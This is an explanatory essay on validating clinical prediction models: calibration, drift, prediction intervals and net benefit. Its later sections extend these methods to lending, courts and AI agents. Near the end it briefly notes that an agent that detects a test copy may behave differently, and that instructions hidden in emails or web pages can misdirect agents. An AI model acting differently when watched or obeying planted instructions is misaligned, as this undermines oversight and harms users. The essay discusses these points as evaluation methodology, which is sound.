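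Collins and colleagues warn that readers may wrongly take "validated" to mean approved for clinical use. Some researchers call a model validated if its AUC at a new site exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, or if the confidence interval for that AUC includes the original one. Van Calster and colleagues find no scientific basis for either rule. The second rule favours small studies, because testing on few patients gives a wide interval that will include almost any original AUC.

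*An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) describes a thyroid cancer model that would easily pass the first rule, with an AUC close to 0.90 at another centre. But only 61 cases occurred there for every 100 the model predicted, and its calibration slope was 0.30. A doctor could have used the model to rank patients by risk, but not to tell them how high their risk was.

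Van Calster and colleagues worry about selective reporting when journals demand an external validation. Suppose a model performs acceptably at half of all hospitals. A team that tests it at one randomly chosen hospital has a 50% chance of a good result, while a team that tests it at three and publishes only the best result has an 87.5% chance.

One reply is that the argument requires a certainty that medicine never has. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, point out that the results of randomized trials may not hold outside the trial setting either, and doctors still base guidelines on them. Van Calster and colleagues would probably accept this. They object to treating validity as a permanent property of a model, but they want researchers to run more and better validations of promising models and develop fewer new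 ones.

### Why one success says little about the next hospital

The 2026 study by Bertsimas and colleagues found that models were worse calibrated at hospitals less like the ones where they were developed. For example, one model was developed using patients at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore who had surgery alone for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. After five years, 22% of these patients were free of recurrence. The average gap between the model's predicted risks and the observed frequencies was below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where 25% and 24% of patients were recurrence-free, but nearly 0.35 in Graz, where 62% were.

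A team that had tested the model only in Rotterdam and Yokohama could have reported successful external validations on two continents. Geographic distance was a poor guide to how similar the patients were. At the Cleveland Clinic, in the same country as Johns Hopkins, 54% of patients were recurrence-free, so on this measure the Johns Hopkins patients were closer to Yokohama's than to Cleveland's.

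Much of the error in Graz probably came from the difference in outcome rates alone. Recurrence-free survival was 40 percentage points higher there than in Baltimore, so a model that predicted the Baltimore average for everyone would have been wrong by 0.40. Bertsimas and colleagues found that the difference in five-year outcome rates tracked calibration error about as well as, or better than, their fuller comparison of predictors and outcomes (correlations of 0.80 and 0.74, against 0.61 and 0.74). They suggest that doctors choose among published models by comparing this rate alone with their own hospital's.

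That check is easy, but the hospital needs five years of follow-up to make it, and the evidence comes from one disease at six academic centres. A similar outcome rate does not make a model useful. The model from Graz was fairly well calibrated in Cleveland, but it gave nearly every patient a risk between about 20% and 45%. Using it to choose who should get chemotherapy was little better than treating everyone.

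### Models that passed and then went out of date

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, passed external tests but later became inaccurate. According to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*, its developers used data from 14,781 patients at 128 centres in eight countries, and researchers initially validated it in several other groups of patients. By 2011, its average predicted mortality in Great Britain and Ireland was 7.6%, but only 2.8% of patients died. Its predictions had risen over the decade partly because surgeons were operating on older patients and on more people with a recent heart attack.

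Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery*, note that poor calibration also distorts the monitoring of hospitals. In 2011, a heart unit with typical patients and 5% mortality would have seemed to do much better than its predicted 7.6%, even though its patients would have been dying at almost twice the national rate. EuroSCORE II replaced the original in 2012, and *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* reports that researchers have recently developed EuroSCORE 3.

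Over time, the kidney-injury models from US veterans' hospitals also kept their AUC but increasingly overestimated risk. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, found this with all seven modelling methods they tried, though the amount of drift varied somewhat by method. Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, reports that random forests and neural networks drifted less than regression models in predicting both kidney injury and death within 30 days.

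A hospital that revalidated its model every year but checked only AUC would have missed the problem in both cases. Davis and colleagues advise hospitals to update a model when its performance is changing rapidly, not only on a fixed one- or two-year schedule.

Models in national use drift too. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) examined a risk score in the same veterans' system, flagging patients above the 90th percentile of risk. The share of all patients whom the score correctly flagged fell from 1.8% to 1.4%. If it flagged exactly a tenth of patients each year, its positive predictive value fell from 18% to 14%. A lower outcome rate could account for some of that fall.

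### Should a model work everywhere?

Futoma and colleagues argue that a model doesn't need to work everywhere to be worth using. In their hypothetical example, a large hospital builds a model that identifies patients at high risk of a contagious diarrhoeal infection, and a prospective study shows that it helps staff prevent outbreaks. A rural partner hospital adopts the model, but it performs badly there because the rural hospital lacks the large hospital's programme to control antibiotic use. That failure gives the large hospital no reason to stop using the model.

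They go further and claim that a model that must work everywhere may end up mediocre at many sites, because it has to ignore some information about local practice, which often predicts outcomes well. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, takes a similar view in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022). He expects models based on biology alone to work the same way for all people, but he thinks hospitals should share recipes for building their own versions of other models.

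Some results favor fitting models locally. The kidney-injury model of Song and colleagues did much worse at one outside system than a model refitted there. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a 2026 review, describes a 20-variable model by Zhang and colleagues that transferred moderately well to five Chinese hospitals and improved after local refitting. In intensive care, *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* found that simple models trained only on local data often did better than complex models trained elsewhere. But QRISK2, the ten-year cardiovascular risk score, performed well across hundreds of general practices without local refitting.

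Local information can also be harmless or harmful for a model to use. A hospital's antibiotic policy is harmless because it changes a patient's real risk of infection. But the choice of scanner for a hip X-ray doesn't change whether the bone is broken, and a network that relies on it adds little to what staff already suspect. Both kinds of information raise the model's score at the hospital where it was developed, and testing it elsewhere is one of the few ways to expose its reliance on the harmful kind.

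Futoma and colleagues recognise that a model can predict accurately for the wrong reasons. They cite a study in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients because they received more intensive care. A model that learned to treat asthma as protective would predict deaths accurately but could lead doctors to send vulnerable patients home. External validation would not reveal this error if other hospitals also gave asthma patients extra care. Futoma and colleagues concede, however, that data from several centres in the target population are the only way to check whether a model generalises to a new institution.

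### Testing only where the model will be used

Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, want researchers to name the intended patients and setting first, then find matching data. They complain that many external validations use whatever dataset is convenient. They cite a review of COVID-19 models in which 35 external validations had a high risk of bias in their choice of participants or data.

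On this view, a model can only be valid for a particular population. The main example is T-MACS, which estimates the chance of a heart attack in emergency patients with chest pain. Its developers built it with data from one Manchester hospital and tested it at others in the city. Those results are relevant to Manchester, but a London hospital would need a new test. A later validation in Australia and New Zealand is useful to hospitals there but offers little evidence about Britain.

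Some models need no external validation. If a hospital builds a model for its own use from a large and representative set of its own patients, careful internal validation already estimates how well the model performs on those it is meant for. The hospital must correct for optimism, which can be large. In a model of muscle injuries in elite footballers, correcting for it by bootstrapping lowered the AUC from 0.64 to 0.59, which removed over a third of the model's margin above chance.

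This exemption is reasonable for a model with a few well-understood predictors. It is riskier for an image network, because a network that relies on a shortcut can pass every internal check and then fail when the hospital replaces its scanners. Sperrin and colleagues acknowledge that some gap in time always remains, since a hospital can only use a model after testing it.

A hospital without enough data or staff to validate a model itself has to rely on results from elsewhere. Sperrin and colleagues call the difference between the tested population and the intended one a "validation gap". They advise describing the gap openly and, where possible, reweighting the tested patients to resemble the intended ones. Reweighting can only adjust for recorded differences, and at one of the Dutch heart-valve hospitals most of the loss in performance remained afterward.

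### Recurring local validation

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes the most radical change. Before using a model, a hospital would test it on its own historical records. It would then run the model in silent mode, recording the predictions without showing them to staff, and compare the predictions with patients' outcomes. Engineers would fine-tune the model on the data from this phase. After launch, the hospital would keep repeating the tests and update the model when performance fell. Software companies already manage many of their models this way.

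Youssef and colleagues argue that local testing suits how companies sell medical AI. A vendor wants to sell one product across many regions, and a few external datasets can't represent all its future customers. Many models also use operational inputs, meaning information about how a hospital delivers care. Youssef and colleagues would ask how a model of hospital readmission could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. Local tests can also measure effects that depend on the staff, such as whether alerts disrupt their work or save money. In a longer preprint, *All models are local* (2023), they write that external validation may not be necessary to establish that a model is reliable or useful.

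The two sides disagree less than the title suggests. A hospital that tests an unchanged commercial model on its own records is performing an external validation by the usual definition, and the later rounds of testing are temporal validations. The dispute is over whether results from other hospitals should count.

Small hospitals may not have enough cases for local testing. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. A heart unit that performs 500 operations a year with 2.8% mortality has 14 deaths a year, so it would need 7 to 14 years to reach that number. A model's calibration can change in that time, as EuroSCORE's did when its ratio of observed to expected deaths halved within ten years.

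Smaller samples can still reveal large errors. The margin of error for the observed-to-expected ratio is roughly ±2/√n as a share of the ratio, where n is the number of observed cases. That gives about ±20% for 100 deaths and ±50% for 14. With EuroSCORE's average prediction of 7.6%, the unit would have expected 38 deaths in 2011 and seen about 14, a difference far too large to be explained by chance. But the unit could not have detected an error of 20% or measured the AUC with any precision. The problem is much smaller for common outcomes. An emergency department with 20,000 visits a year and sepsis in 2% of them would see 400 cases.

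Fine-tuning makes the shortage of local data worse, because patients whose data tuned the model cannot also provide a fair test of it. Youssef and colleagues reply that even a little local data can help, and cite a general model of patient deterioration that researchers adapted to COVID-19 with data from the first few weeks of the pandemic. They expect access to historical records to become normal, and suggest a silent pilot where records don't exist. They reject relying on a test at a similar hospital, because no validated measure of similarity exists and two hospitals with similar patients may have very different equipment and routines.

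A silent pilot takes staff and computing, and patients get no benefit from the model during the pilot. Sperrin and colleagues doubt that a large family of locally tailored models would be easy to maintain, or that it would be easy to track where each came from. Futoma and colleagues, who favour local models, say that self-updating systems pose enormous regulatory challenges. The burden would fall hardest on poor regions. Mitchell, Dee and Celi (2021), in *Generalisability through local validation*, warn that repeatedly leaving regions with little data out of research may perpetuate global health inequity. A hospital in such a region would also struggle to test a model itself.

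Other methodologists still support external validation. Three months after the letter by Youssef and colleagues, though not in reply to it, Riley and colleagues called such studies important but often neglected. Van Calster and colleagues had already recommended local validation before use, in addition to tests at many other sites. Doing both seems better than replacing one with the other. A hospital can't run a silent pilot for every product on the market, and results from other hospitals are its best way to decide which one to pilot.

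### When a prediction changes the outcome

If doctors act on a correct prediction and prevent the outcome, the prediction looks wrong in the record. More data cannot solve this problem with repeated testing.

Suppose a model correctly estimates a 40% risk of a complication for 100 patients and a 5% risk for another 900. The hospital then starts treating the 100 high-risk patients, which halves their risk.

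| | Before doctors act on the predictions | After they treat the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Complications among the 100 high-risk patients | 40 | 20 |
| Complications among the other 900 | 45 | 45 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The model has helped prevent 20 complications, but every measure of its performance has worsened. A routine update could then do harm. If engineers refit the model to the new records, it will estimate the high-risk group's risk at 20%. A hospital that treats only patients with a predicted risk above 30% would stop treating this group, and about 40 of them would again have complications.

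Feedback can also hide a model's errors. Futoma and colleagues note that many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% risk of death when only 60% would die with full treatment. If doctors believe the model and stop treating half of them, all 50 of those patients may die, along with 30 of the others. Those 80 deaths match the predicted rate, so the model appears perfectly calibrated.

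The underlying difficulty, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, is that nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention. They add that using a model may lead staff to measure its predictors more carefully, which can also make its predictions less accurate. Silent testing avoids these effects because nobody acts on the scores. Once the model is live, a fall in its AUC could mean that it has gone out of date or that it is helping staff prevent the outcomes it predicts. To tell which, the hospital needs to know who received treatment and how well the treatment works.

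Feedback does not explain every case of drift. Davis and colleagues ran their kidney-injury models on stored records, so no doctor could have responded to the predictions.

### What one external validation can establish

One well-run external validation estimates how accurate a model was for one group of patients in one period. A poor result disproves any claim that the model works everywhere and may expose overfitting or a shortcut, but the model may still be useful at its original hospital. A good result shows that the model's performance did not depend entirely on features peculiar to the development data. It doesn't show that acting on the predictions helps patients, which depends on what staff do and whether the treatment works.

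Validation at a single site also can't show how much performance varies between sites. Suppose a model's true AUC varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.05, a little less than for the COVID-19 model by Wang and colleagues. The difference in AUC between two randomly chosen hospitals then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07. If the model has an AUC of 0.80 at the first hospital, the plausible range at the second is about 0.66 to 0.94. Testing ten times as many patients at the first hospital would barely narrow that range, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from differences between hospitals.

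## Which clinical methods could other fields adopt?

Banks, courts and companies that use AI agents could adopt nearly all the methods that clinical researchers use to test prediction models. (An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps.) The formulas need little change, but suitable data are harder to get. The methods work best when several sites record the same outcome in the same way and someone learns the outcome for every person who received a prediction. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, nor does a court learn whether a detained defendant would have offended. People may not even agree on what counts as success for an AI agent.

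### Internal–external cross-validation

Developers with data from several sites can leave out each site in turn, fit the model on the others and test it on the site they left out, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues did with five Dutch hospitals. They must repeat every step in each round, including the choice of predictors, or information about the test site will leak into the model. The procedure gives one result per site, and these results show how well the method of building the model works at places that contributed no data. The developers then use the data from all the sites to fit the model they will release.

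*Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models* (Takada, Nijman and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to about 870,000 people aged 55 or over at 225 general practices in England. It compared eight models of heart failure risk, each fitted 225 times. The table shows three of the models. The last allows for curved effects and interactions between predictors, so it has 66 coefficients. The observed-to-expected ratio is for heart failure within five years, and the brackets give 95% prediction intervals for a new practice.

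| Model | AUC | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 predictors, 4 coefficients | 0.79 (0.74–0.84) | 0.96 (0.60–1.53) |
| 8 predictors, 8 coefficients | 0.81 (0.76–0.85) | 0.95 (0.64–1.41) |
| 8 predictors, 66 coefficients | 0.81 (0.74–0.86) | 0.94 (0.57–1.53) |

The extra coefficients did not improve the AUC, and they made both measures vary more between practices. A developer who looked only at pooled results would have missed this variation. Going from four predictors to eight slightly increased the variation in AUC but made the observed-to-expected ratio more consistent, so Takada and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that adding predictors also made performance less consistent.

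This design is harder to manipulate than a random split, which developers can repeat until they get a result they like, as Collins and colleagues point out. But Riley and colleagues warn in their 2016 article that each round needs enough patients to fit a sound model, because otherwise a poor result may only reflect overfitting. For databases with hundreds of sites, they suggest the simpler option of setting aside 20 or more sites, chosen in advance to cover a wide range of settings. Neither design shows much about how a model would perform in places unlike any of the sites in the data. The 225 practices were all in England, so the intervals don't apply to a clinic in Brazil.

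A lender could train a model on all regions but one, test it on the region left out, and repeat this for each region. Researchers who study reoffending could do the same with counties. Both would need an outcome that means the same thing everywhere. If police in one county make more arrests for the same behaviour, a model that predicts rearrest will seem to fail there even if it predicts reoffending correctly.

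Retraining a large language model once for every site would cost far too much. But the company that builds an agent on top of one writes the agent's instructions, selects its tools and limits what it may do without approval. The company could make these choices using all but one of its test codebases, try the agent on the one left out, and repeat for each codebase. Doing so would reveal instructions that work only on the codebases used to tune them, but not what the underlying model had memorised, because a public codebase may have been in its training data.

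### A prediction interval for the next site

The prediction interval for a new site is the pooled average ± t · √(τ² + SE²), where τ is the standard deviation of true performance between sites and SE is the standard error of the average. With many sites, t is close to 2, but it must be larger with few sites because the estimate of τ is rough. In its handbook, Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, takes t from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of sites.

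The formula assumes that true performance follows a bell curve across sites. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, checked this by simulating sets of 1,000 studies with 500,000 patients each. The AUCs were often skewed, but their logits, ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), were much closer to a bell curve. Snell and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the interval on the logit scale and converting its limits back to AUCs.

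The second version of Epic's sepsis model, which Wong and colleagues tested at four health systems, makes a good example.

| Health system | AUC | Logit of AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 1.516 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 1.735 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 2.197 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 2.442 |

The logits average 1.973, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.88, and their standard deviation is 0.423. Each system had more than 1,300 sepsis cases, so chance contributes very little to that spread and 0.423 can stand in for τ. The standard error of the average is 0.423/√4, or 0.211. With 3 degrees of freedom, t is 3.18, so the interval is

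1.973 ± 3.18 × √(0.423² + 0.211²) = 1.973 ± 1.504,

or 0.469 to 3.477. Converted back, that is an AUC of 0.62 to 0.97. (Without the logits, the upper limit would be 1.04, which is impossible.) At a fifth health system, the model might be nearly perfect, or it might rank patients about as badly as the first version did at Michigan in 2021. The four systems tested 227,091 visits between them, but for this purpose they count as four observations.

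Much of the interval's width comes from having so few sites. If 20 health systems had produced the same average and standard deviation, it would be 0.74 to 0.95.

Statisticians disagree about how to calculate such intervals when there are few sites. Snell and colleagues use k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of sites, which would widen the interval here to 0.48 to 0.98. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, see no convincing theoretical basis for k − 2. They also show that a 95% interval covers 95% of new sites only on average over many meta-analyses. With few studies, most intervals cover nearly all new sites but some cover far fewer than 95%, and researchers can't tell which kind they have. Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta‐analysis*, found the usual interval reliable only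 when sites really differ and their studies are of similar size. Cochrane recommends prediction intervals when there are about five studies or more. The range of 0.62 to 0.97 is therefore best read as showing how little can be predicted about a fifth site from four.

A hospital may be able to narrow the range using what it knows about itself. Michigan and Oregon had the lower AUCs and supplied data only from large referral centres. There, 39% and 44% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% at Emory and 60% at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches the hospital. That is a reasonable guess, but four health systems are too few to establish a pattern.

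A company that sells credit scores could publish an interval based on its results at different lenders, and the makers of a tool for courts could do the same across counties. The interval would fail when something changes everywhere at once. Results from 50 lenders in a year of low unemployment may be very similar and still poorly predict results in a recession, which would affect all 50. To cover that risk, the tests would have to include different years as well as different lenders.

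### Checking and correcting predicted risks

To check calibration, researchers plot the observed frequency of the outcome against the predicted risk. Riley and colleagues, in their 2024 guide, ask for a smooth curve across the whole range of predictions, with a confidence interval. If the curve is off, the hospital can fit a correction on its own patients:

log-odds of the corrected risk = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk.

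The intercept a moves all the risks up or down, and the slope b spreads them out or pulls them together. A site with few cases can set b to 1 and estimate only a.

Suppose a hospital finds that a = −0.5 and b = 0.7. A predicted risk of 10% then becomes 12%, 50% becomes 38% and 90% becomes 74%. The order of the patients does not change, so the method cannot improve a poor ranking, but it takes little effort and is often effective. In the trials that Gulati and colleagues used, it removed 93% of the typical calibration error.

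A site may also need to reset alert thresholds. Michigan would have needed a threshold of 14 to detect 60% of sepsis cases with the second version of Epic's sepsis model, while Oregon would have needed 29, MetroHealth 35 and Emory 37. Each health system had already tuned the model on its own records. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, its alert would have missed far more than 40% of cases.

Researchers have often skipped even the basic check of calibration. Riley and colleagues (2016) cite a review of 78 external validation studies published in 2010. Of these, 68% did not report evaluating calibration, and only 14% showed a calibration plot.

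Recalibration suits lending well, because the predicted chance of default affects the interest rate and the reserves a bank needs, and a bank sees many defaults each year. But the bank can fit the correction only to people it lent to, so the correction may be wrong for applicants it would once have rejected.

Tools that courts use often give a category instead of a percentage. Researchers can still compare the reoffending rate in each category with the rate judges would expect from the tool's manual. Recalibrating with one intercept and one slope for everyone will not correct errors that differ between groups. For example, Wisconsin's dropout scores underestimated the chances of graduating more for white pupils than for other pupils. Separate corrections for each group could fix this, but they would make a person's score depend on race, which the law may not allow.

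An AI agent gives no probability unless asked, but a company could have its agent estimate the chance that each piece of work is correct and compare the estimates with the results of later checks. If work rated at 90% passes only 70% of the time, the company could lower the estimates or send more of the work to a person. This works only if the checks are reliable. A program can pass all its automated tests and still contain a security hole, so calibrating against the tests would make the agent's confidence match the chance of passing them rather than the chance that the program is correct.

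### Net benefit

Gulati and colleagues used net benefit to judge whether acting on a model's predictions does more good than harm. For an alert, anyone can calculate it from published figures:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × p / (1 − p).

Here p is the threshold, the risk at which a decision-maker would be equally willing to act or not.

At Michigan, 4.1% of the visits in the analysis involved sepsis. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.83, Epic's second version produced 0.60 × 0.041 = 0.0246 true positives and 0.17 × 0.959 = 0.163 false positives per visit. If the threshold probability p is 0.10, each false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive, and the net benefit is 0.0246 − 0.163/9, or about 0.0065. This is equivalent to finding 6.5 sepsis cases per 1,000 visits with no false alarms. If p is 0.15, each false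 positive counts 0.176 times as much as a true positive and the net benefit is about −0.004, so a hospital would do better to ignore the alert.

The net benefit reaches zero at p = 0.13, the alert's positive predictive value, because an alert is worth acting on only if the risk among flagged patients exceeds the risk at which a hospital would act. A hospital willing to act at a risk below about 2% should treat everyone, since even patients without an alert had a 2% risk. The alert is therefore useful to hospitals with a threshold between 2% and 13%.

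The same calculation for all four health systems gives a different order from the AUC.

| Health system | AUC | Visits with sepsis | Net benefit per 1,000 visits, p = 0.10 | Net benefit per 1,000 visits, p = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 6 | −4 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26 | 19 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 15 | 11 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 6 | 4 |

At p = 0.10, MetroHealth gained no more per visit than Michigan, although its AUC was 0.10 higher, because sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth. Oregon gained the most because sepsis was common there. The published sensitivities and specificities are rounded, so these figures could be off by about one per 1,000.

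A negative net benefit applies to the alert at one setting. A hospital with p = 0.15 could raise the score at which the alert fires. The alert would then catch fewer cases but cause fewer false alarms, and its net benefit might become positive again. Studies should therefore report net benefit over a range of thresholds, with the alert set to match each one.

Net benefit is easiest to use in lending, where banks can calculate the threshold from their profits and losses. If a default costs a bank $9,000 and a good loan earns it $1,000, the bank breaks even at a default risk of 10%, so the threshold p is 0.10.

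No market sets the threshold for detaining someone before trial. Setting p = 0.10 in the formula means accepting up to nine needless detentions for each one that prevents a crime. Many people would reject that trade-off, but having to state it is an advantage, because a court that uses a cut-off score makes the same trade-off without saying so. However, the formula gives a single total, which would be the same whether the needless detentions were spread evenly over a city or concentrated in one neighbourhood.

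For an AI agent, the method could help set up a monitor that holds suspicious actions for human review. A company that would accept 999 unnecessary reviews to prevent one harmful action has p = 0.001. Each false alarm then has very little weight, so the result depends mostly on how common harmful actions are and how many of them the monitor catches. If the company has seen only two or three harmful actions, it can't estimate either number well enough for the calculation to help.

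### Silent testing on live cases

In a silent test, a hospital runs a model on live data without showing staff the scores. Beforehand, it fixes the model version, the alert threshold and the outcome definition. During the test, it stores every score with the time it appeared, to compare with the outcomes later. This can expose faults that a test on stored records would miss. For example, a database may label a laboratory result with the time a nurse drew the blood, although the live system receives the result an hour later.

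A silent test is much easier to arrange before staff have come to rely on any model. When the four health systems in the Epic study switched to the second version of the sepsis model, that version began to trigger the alerts while the first ran silently. Doctors who respond to an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and both count towards the Sepsis-3 definition, so the new version's alerts could have helped make its own predictions come true. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely. Wong and colleagues write that running both versions silently would have been ideal, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

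A bank can run a new credit model silently beside its current one, but it will learn the outcomes only for people the current model approves. If the new model would have approved 200 applicants whom the current one rejected, the bank can't tell from this test whether they would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of them and accepting some losses. A court could hardly release defendants at random for the same purpose, but researchers can compare similar defendants whose cases happened to go to stricter or more lenient judges.

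Silent tests are harder to use with AI agents because each step depends on the one before. An agent could propose an action at every step while an employee does the work, but once the employee does something different, the agent faces a situation that its own choices would not have produced. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the agent agrees with the employee 95% of the time, independently at each step. They would agree on every step in only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of tasks. In the other 64%, evaluators can't tell from the record how the agent would have finished, or whether it would have noticed its own mistake.

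Companies can instead let the agent finish its task in an isolated copy of the system. But the copy has no real customers or colleagues to reply to the agent, and an agent that can tell it is in a copy may act differently. A later stage could let the agent act on real tasks, with a person approving every step that is hard to undo. Those approvals would affect the result, so this stage would no longer be a silent test.

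### How many cases are enough?

Many validation studies fall short of the rule of thumb of 100 to 200 people in the smaller outcome group. Of the 78 studies from 2010, 46% had fewer than 100 cases. The guide *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* cites a review of COVID-19 models in which the share was 79%. It also warns that studies above the minimum can still be imprecise.

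It makes more sense to base the sample size on how precise the answer must be. With n cases, the observed-to-expected ratio has a margin of error of roughly 2/√n, so a 10% margin requires about 400 cases and a 5% margin about 1,600. At Michigan's sepsis rate, 400 cases would mean nearly 10,000 visits. A large bank could reach 400 cases in weeks. A county that releases 300 people a year, 20% of whom are rearrested, would need almost seven years, and the law or policing might change in that time.

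The most important failures of an AI agent may never occur during testing. If an agent completes n independent tasks without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper 95% confidence limit. A rate of 1% therefore remains possible after 300 tasks without a serious failure, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such tasks.

The tasks are also rarely independent. Tasks from one codebase share its programming language, its documentation and its quirks, much as patients at one hospital share its doctors. If a test includes m tasks from each codebase and results within a codebase have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of tasks is

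n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If a test has 100 tasks from each of 10 codebases, and results on tasks from the same codebase have a correlation of 0.1, its 1,000 tasks give about as much information as 92 independent tasks (1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1)). Taking 10 tasks from each of 100 codebases would raise that to about 526 with the same total number of tasks.

### Checklists for reporting and bias

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what researchers should report about a prediction model, including where the data came from, how many participants and cases there were, and how well the model performed, with confidence intervals. PROBAST+AI updates PROBAST, a checklist for assessing risk of bias.

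Several of the PROBAST questions that Riley and colleagues reproduce in their 2024 guide would be useful in any field. One is whether all the predictors will be available when the model makes its prediction. Another is whether the outcome definition leaves out the predictors. The first version of Epic's sepsis model fails that test under Sepsis-3, because antibiotics are both a predictor and part of the definition. A third is whether whoever determined the outcome knew the predictors. Parole officers who see that someone has a high risk score may watch that person more closely and record more violations, which would make the score look more accurate than it is.

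Researchers follow the reporting checklists only in part. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* reviewed 53 studies and found that those using machine learning reported an average of 28% of the TRIPOD+AI items, while those using conventional statistics reported 38% of the original TRIPOD items. The comparison is a little unfair to machine learning, since TRIPOD+AI appeared in 2024, after much of the research on COVID-19. Other reviews found higher rates. *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* found a median of 65% in 30 studies of oesophageal cancer, and *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* found an average of 60% in 28 studies of cancer patients. Reviewers may differ in how strictly they score, so these numbers are weak evidence that one specialty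 reports better than another.

Publishing a checklist seems to change little by itself, at least at first. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* compared 214 orthopaedic surgery abstracts from before the guideline with 308 from the 18 months after it. The share that gave the numbers of both participants and outcome events rose from 33% to 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the 522 abstracts met all four criteria that the study combined.

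The items researchers leave out are often the ones a new site needs most. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* reviewed 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care. Of these, 64 reported an AUC, but only 38 reported calibration, 37 reported clinical usefulness (for example, as net benefit), and three included a prospective test. Of the 28 studies of cancer patients, only five addressed variation in performance and only four addressed updating the model. In the review of oesophageal cancer, 36% of the multicentre studies measured how much the data differed between centres.

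Similar guidance is starting to appear for general-purpose AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes STREAM, a standard for reporting benchmark tests of AI models that initially focuses on chemical and biological threats. STREAM does not cover experiments that randomly give some people access to an AI system, and the paper offers 33 guidelines for these. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's weights or training data, so anyone who wants to repeat a test depends on records of the prompts, the settings and the exact version. Most clinical checklists did not have to address this problem.

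### What counts as a site for an AI agent?

A hospital is a useful unit for external validation because its patients share many things that the data do not record, such as staff habits, and because the model's next user will probably be another hospital. An organisation is a useful unit for testing AI agents for similar reasons. Its tasks share software, access rules, jargon and ways of asking for help, and a company that sells agents wants to know how well they will work for its next customer.

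The choice of what to treat as a site depends on the decision. A company that already uses a coding agent and wants to extend it to a new project should treat each codebase as a site. If it plans to give its sales staff an agent that only engineers have used, it should treat each group of users as a site. The wrong choice can make results look far too consistent. For example, an agent may do equally well on 50 codebases at one firm because the same engineers maintain all of them.

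Suppose a developer tests an agent on many tasks at each of five companies, and it succeeds on 40%, 55%, 60%, 70% and 75% of them. The average is 60%. The prediction interval for a sixth company, calculated on the logit scale with 4 degrees of freedom, runs from about 21% to 90%. A buyer who sees only the average would not know that the agent might fail at four out of five tasks.

The clinical method does not transfer fully to AI agents, because companies may give them very different tasks. Every hospital in a sepsis study predicts the same disease, whereas one company may ask its agent to fix small bugs and another may ask it to redesign a payment system. A difference in success rates then partly reflects the difficulty of the work. Giving every company the same standard tasks would remove that problem, but also much of the local variation that the test is meant to measure. A compromise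 would be to use both standard tasks and tasks from each company's own recent work, and to report the results separately.

The agent also changes faster than most clinical models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists model updates during a study as a threat to its validity and recommends fixing the version. It advises treating a single study as evidence about one configuration of system, task, user group and organisation. By that standard, an interval estimated from five companies no longer applies once the developer replaces the underlying model, unless tests of several versions show that the differences between companies stay much the same.

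A prediction interval also assumes that the next site comes from the same population as the past ones. No one selects a hospital's patients to defeat a sepsis model, but people may hide instructions in emails or web pages to misdirect an AI agent that reads them, and they can look for the organisation where the attack works best. An attack that succeeds at one site may succeed within days at every site that uses the same model. Averages and intervals calculated from past sites cannot measure that risk, so testers need to search for the worst case.

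## Who should run the tests, and what should be disclosed?

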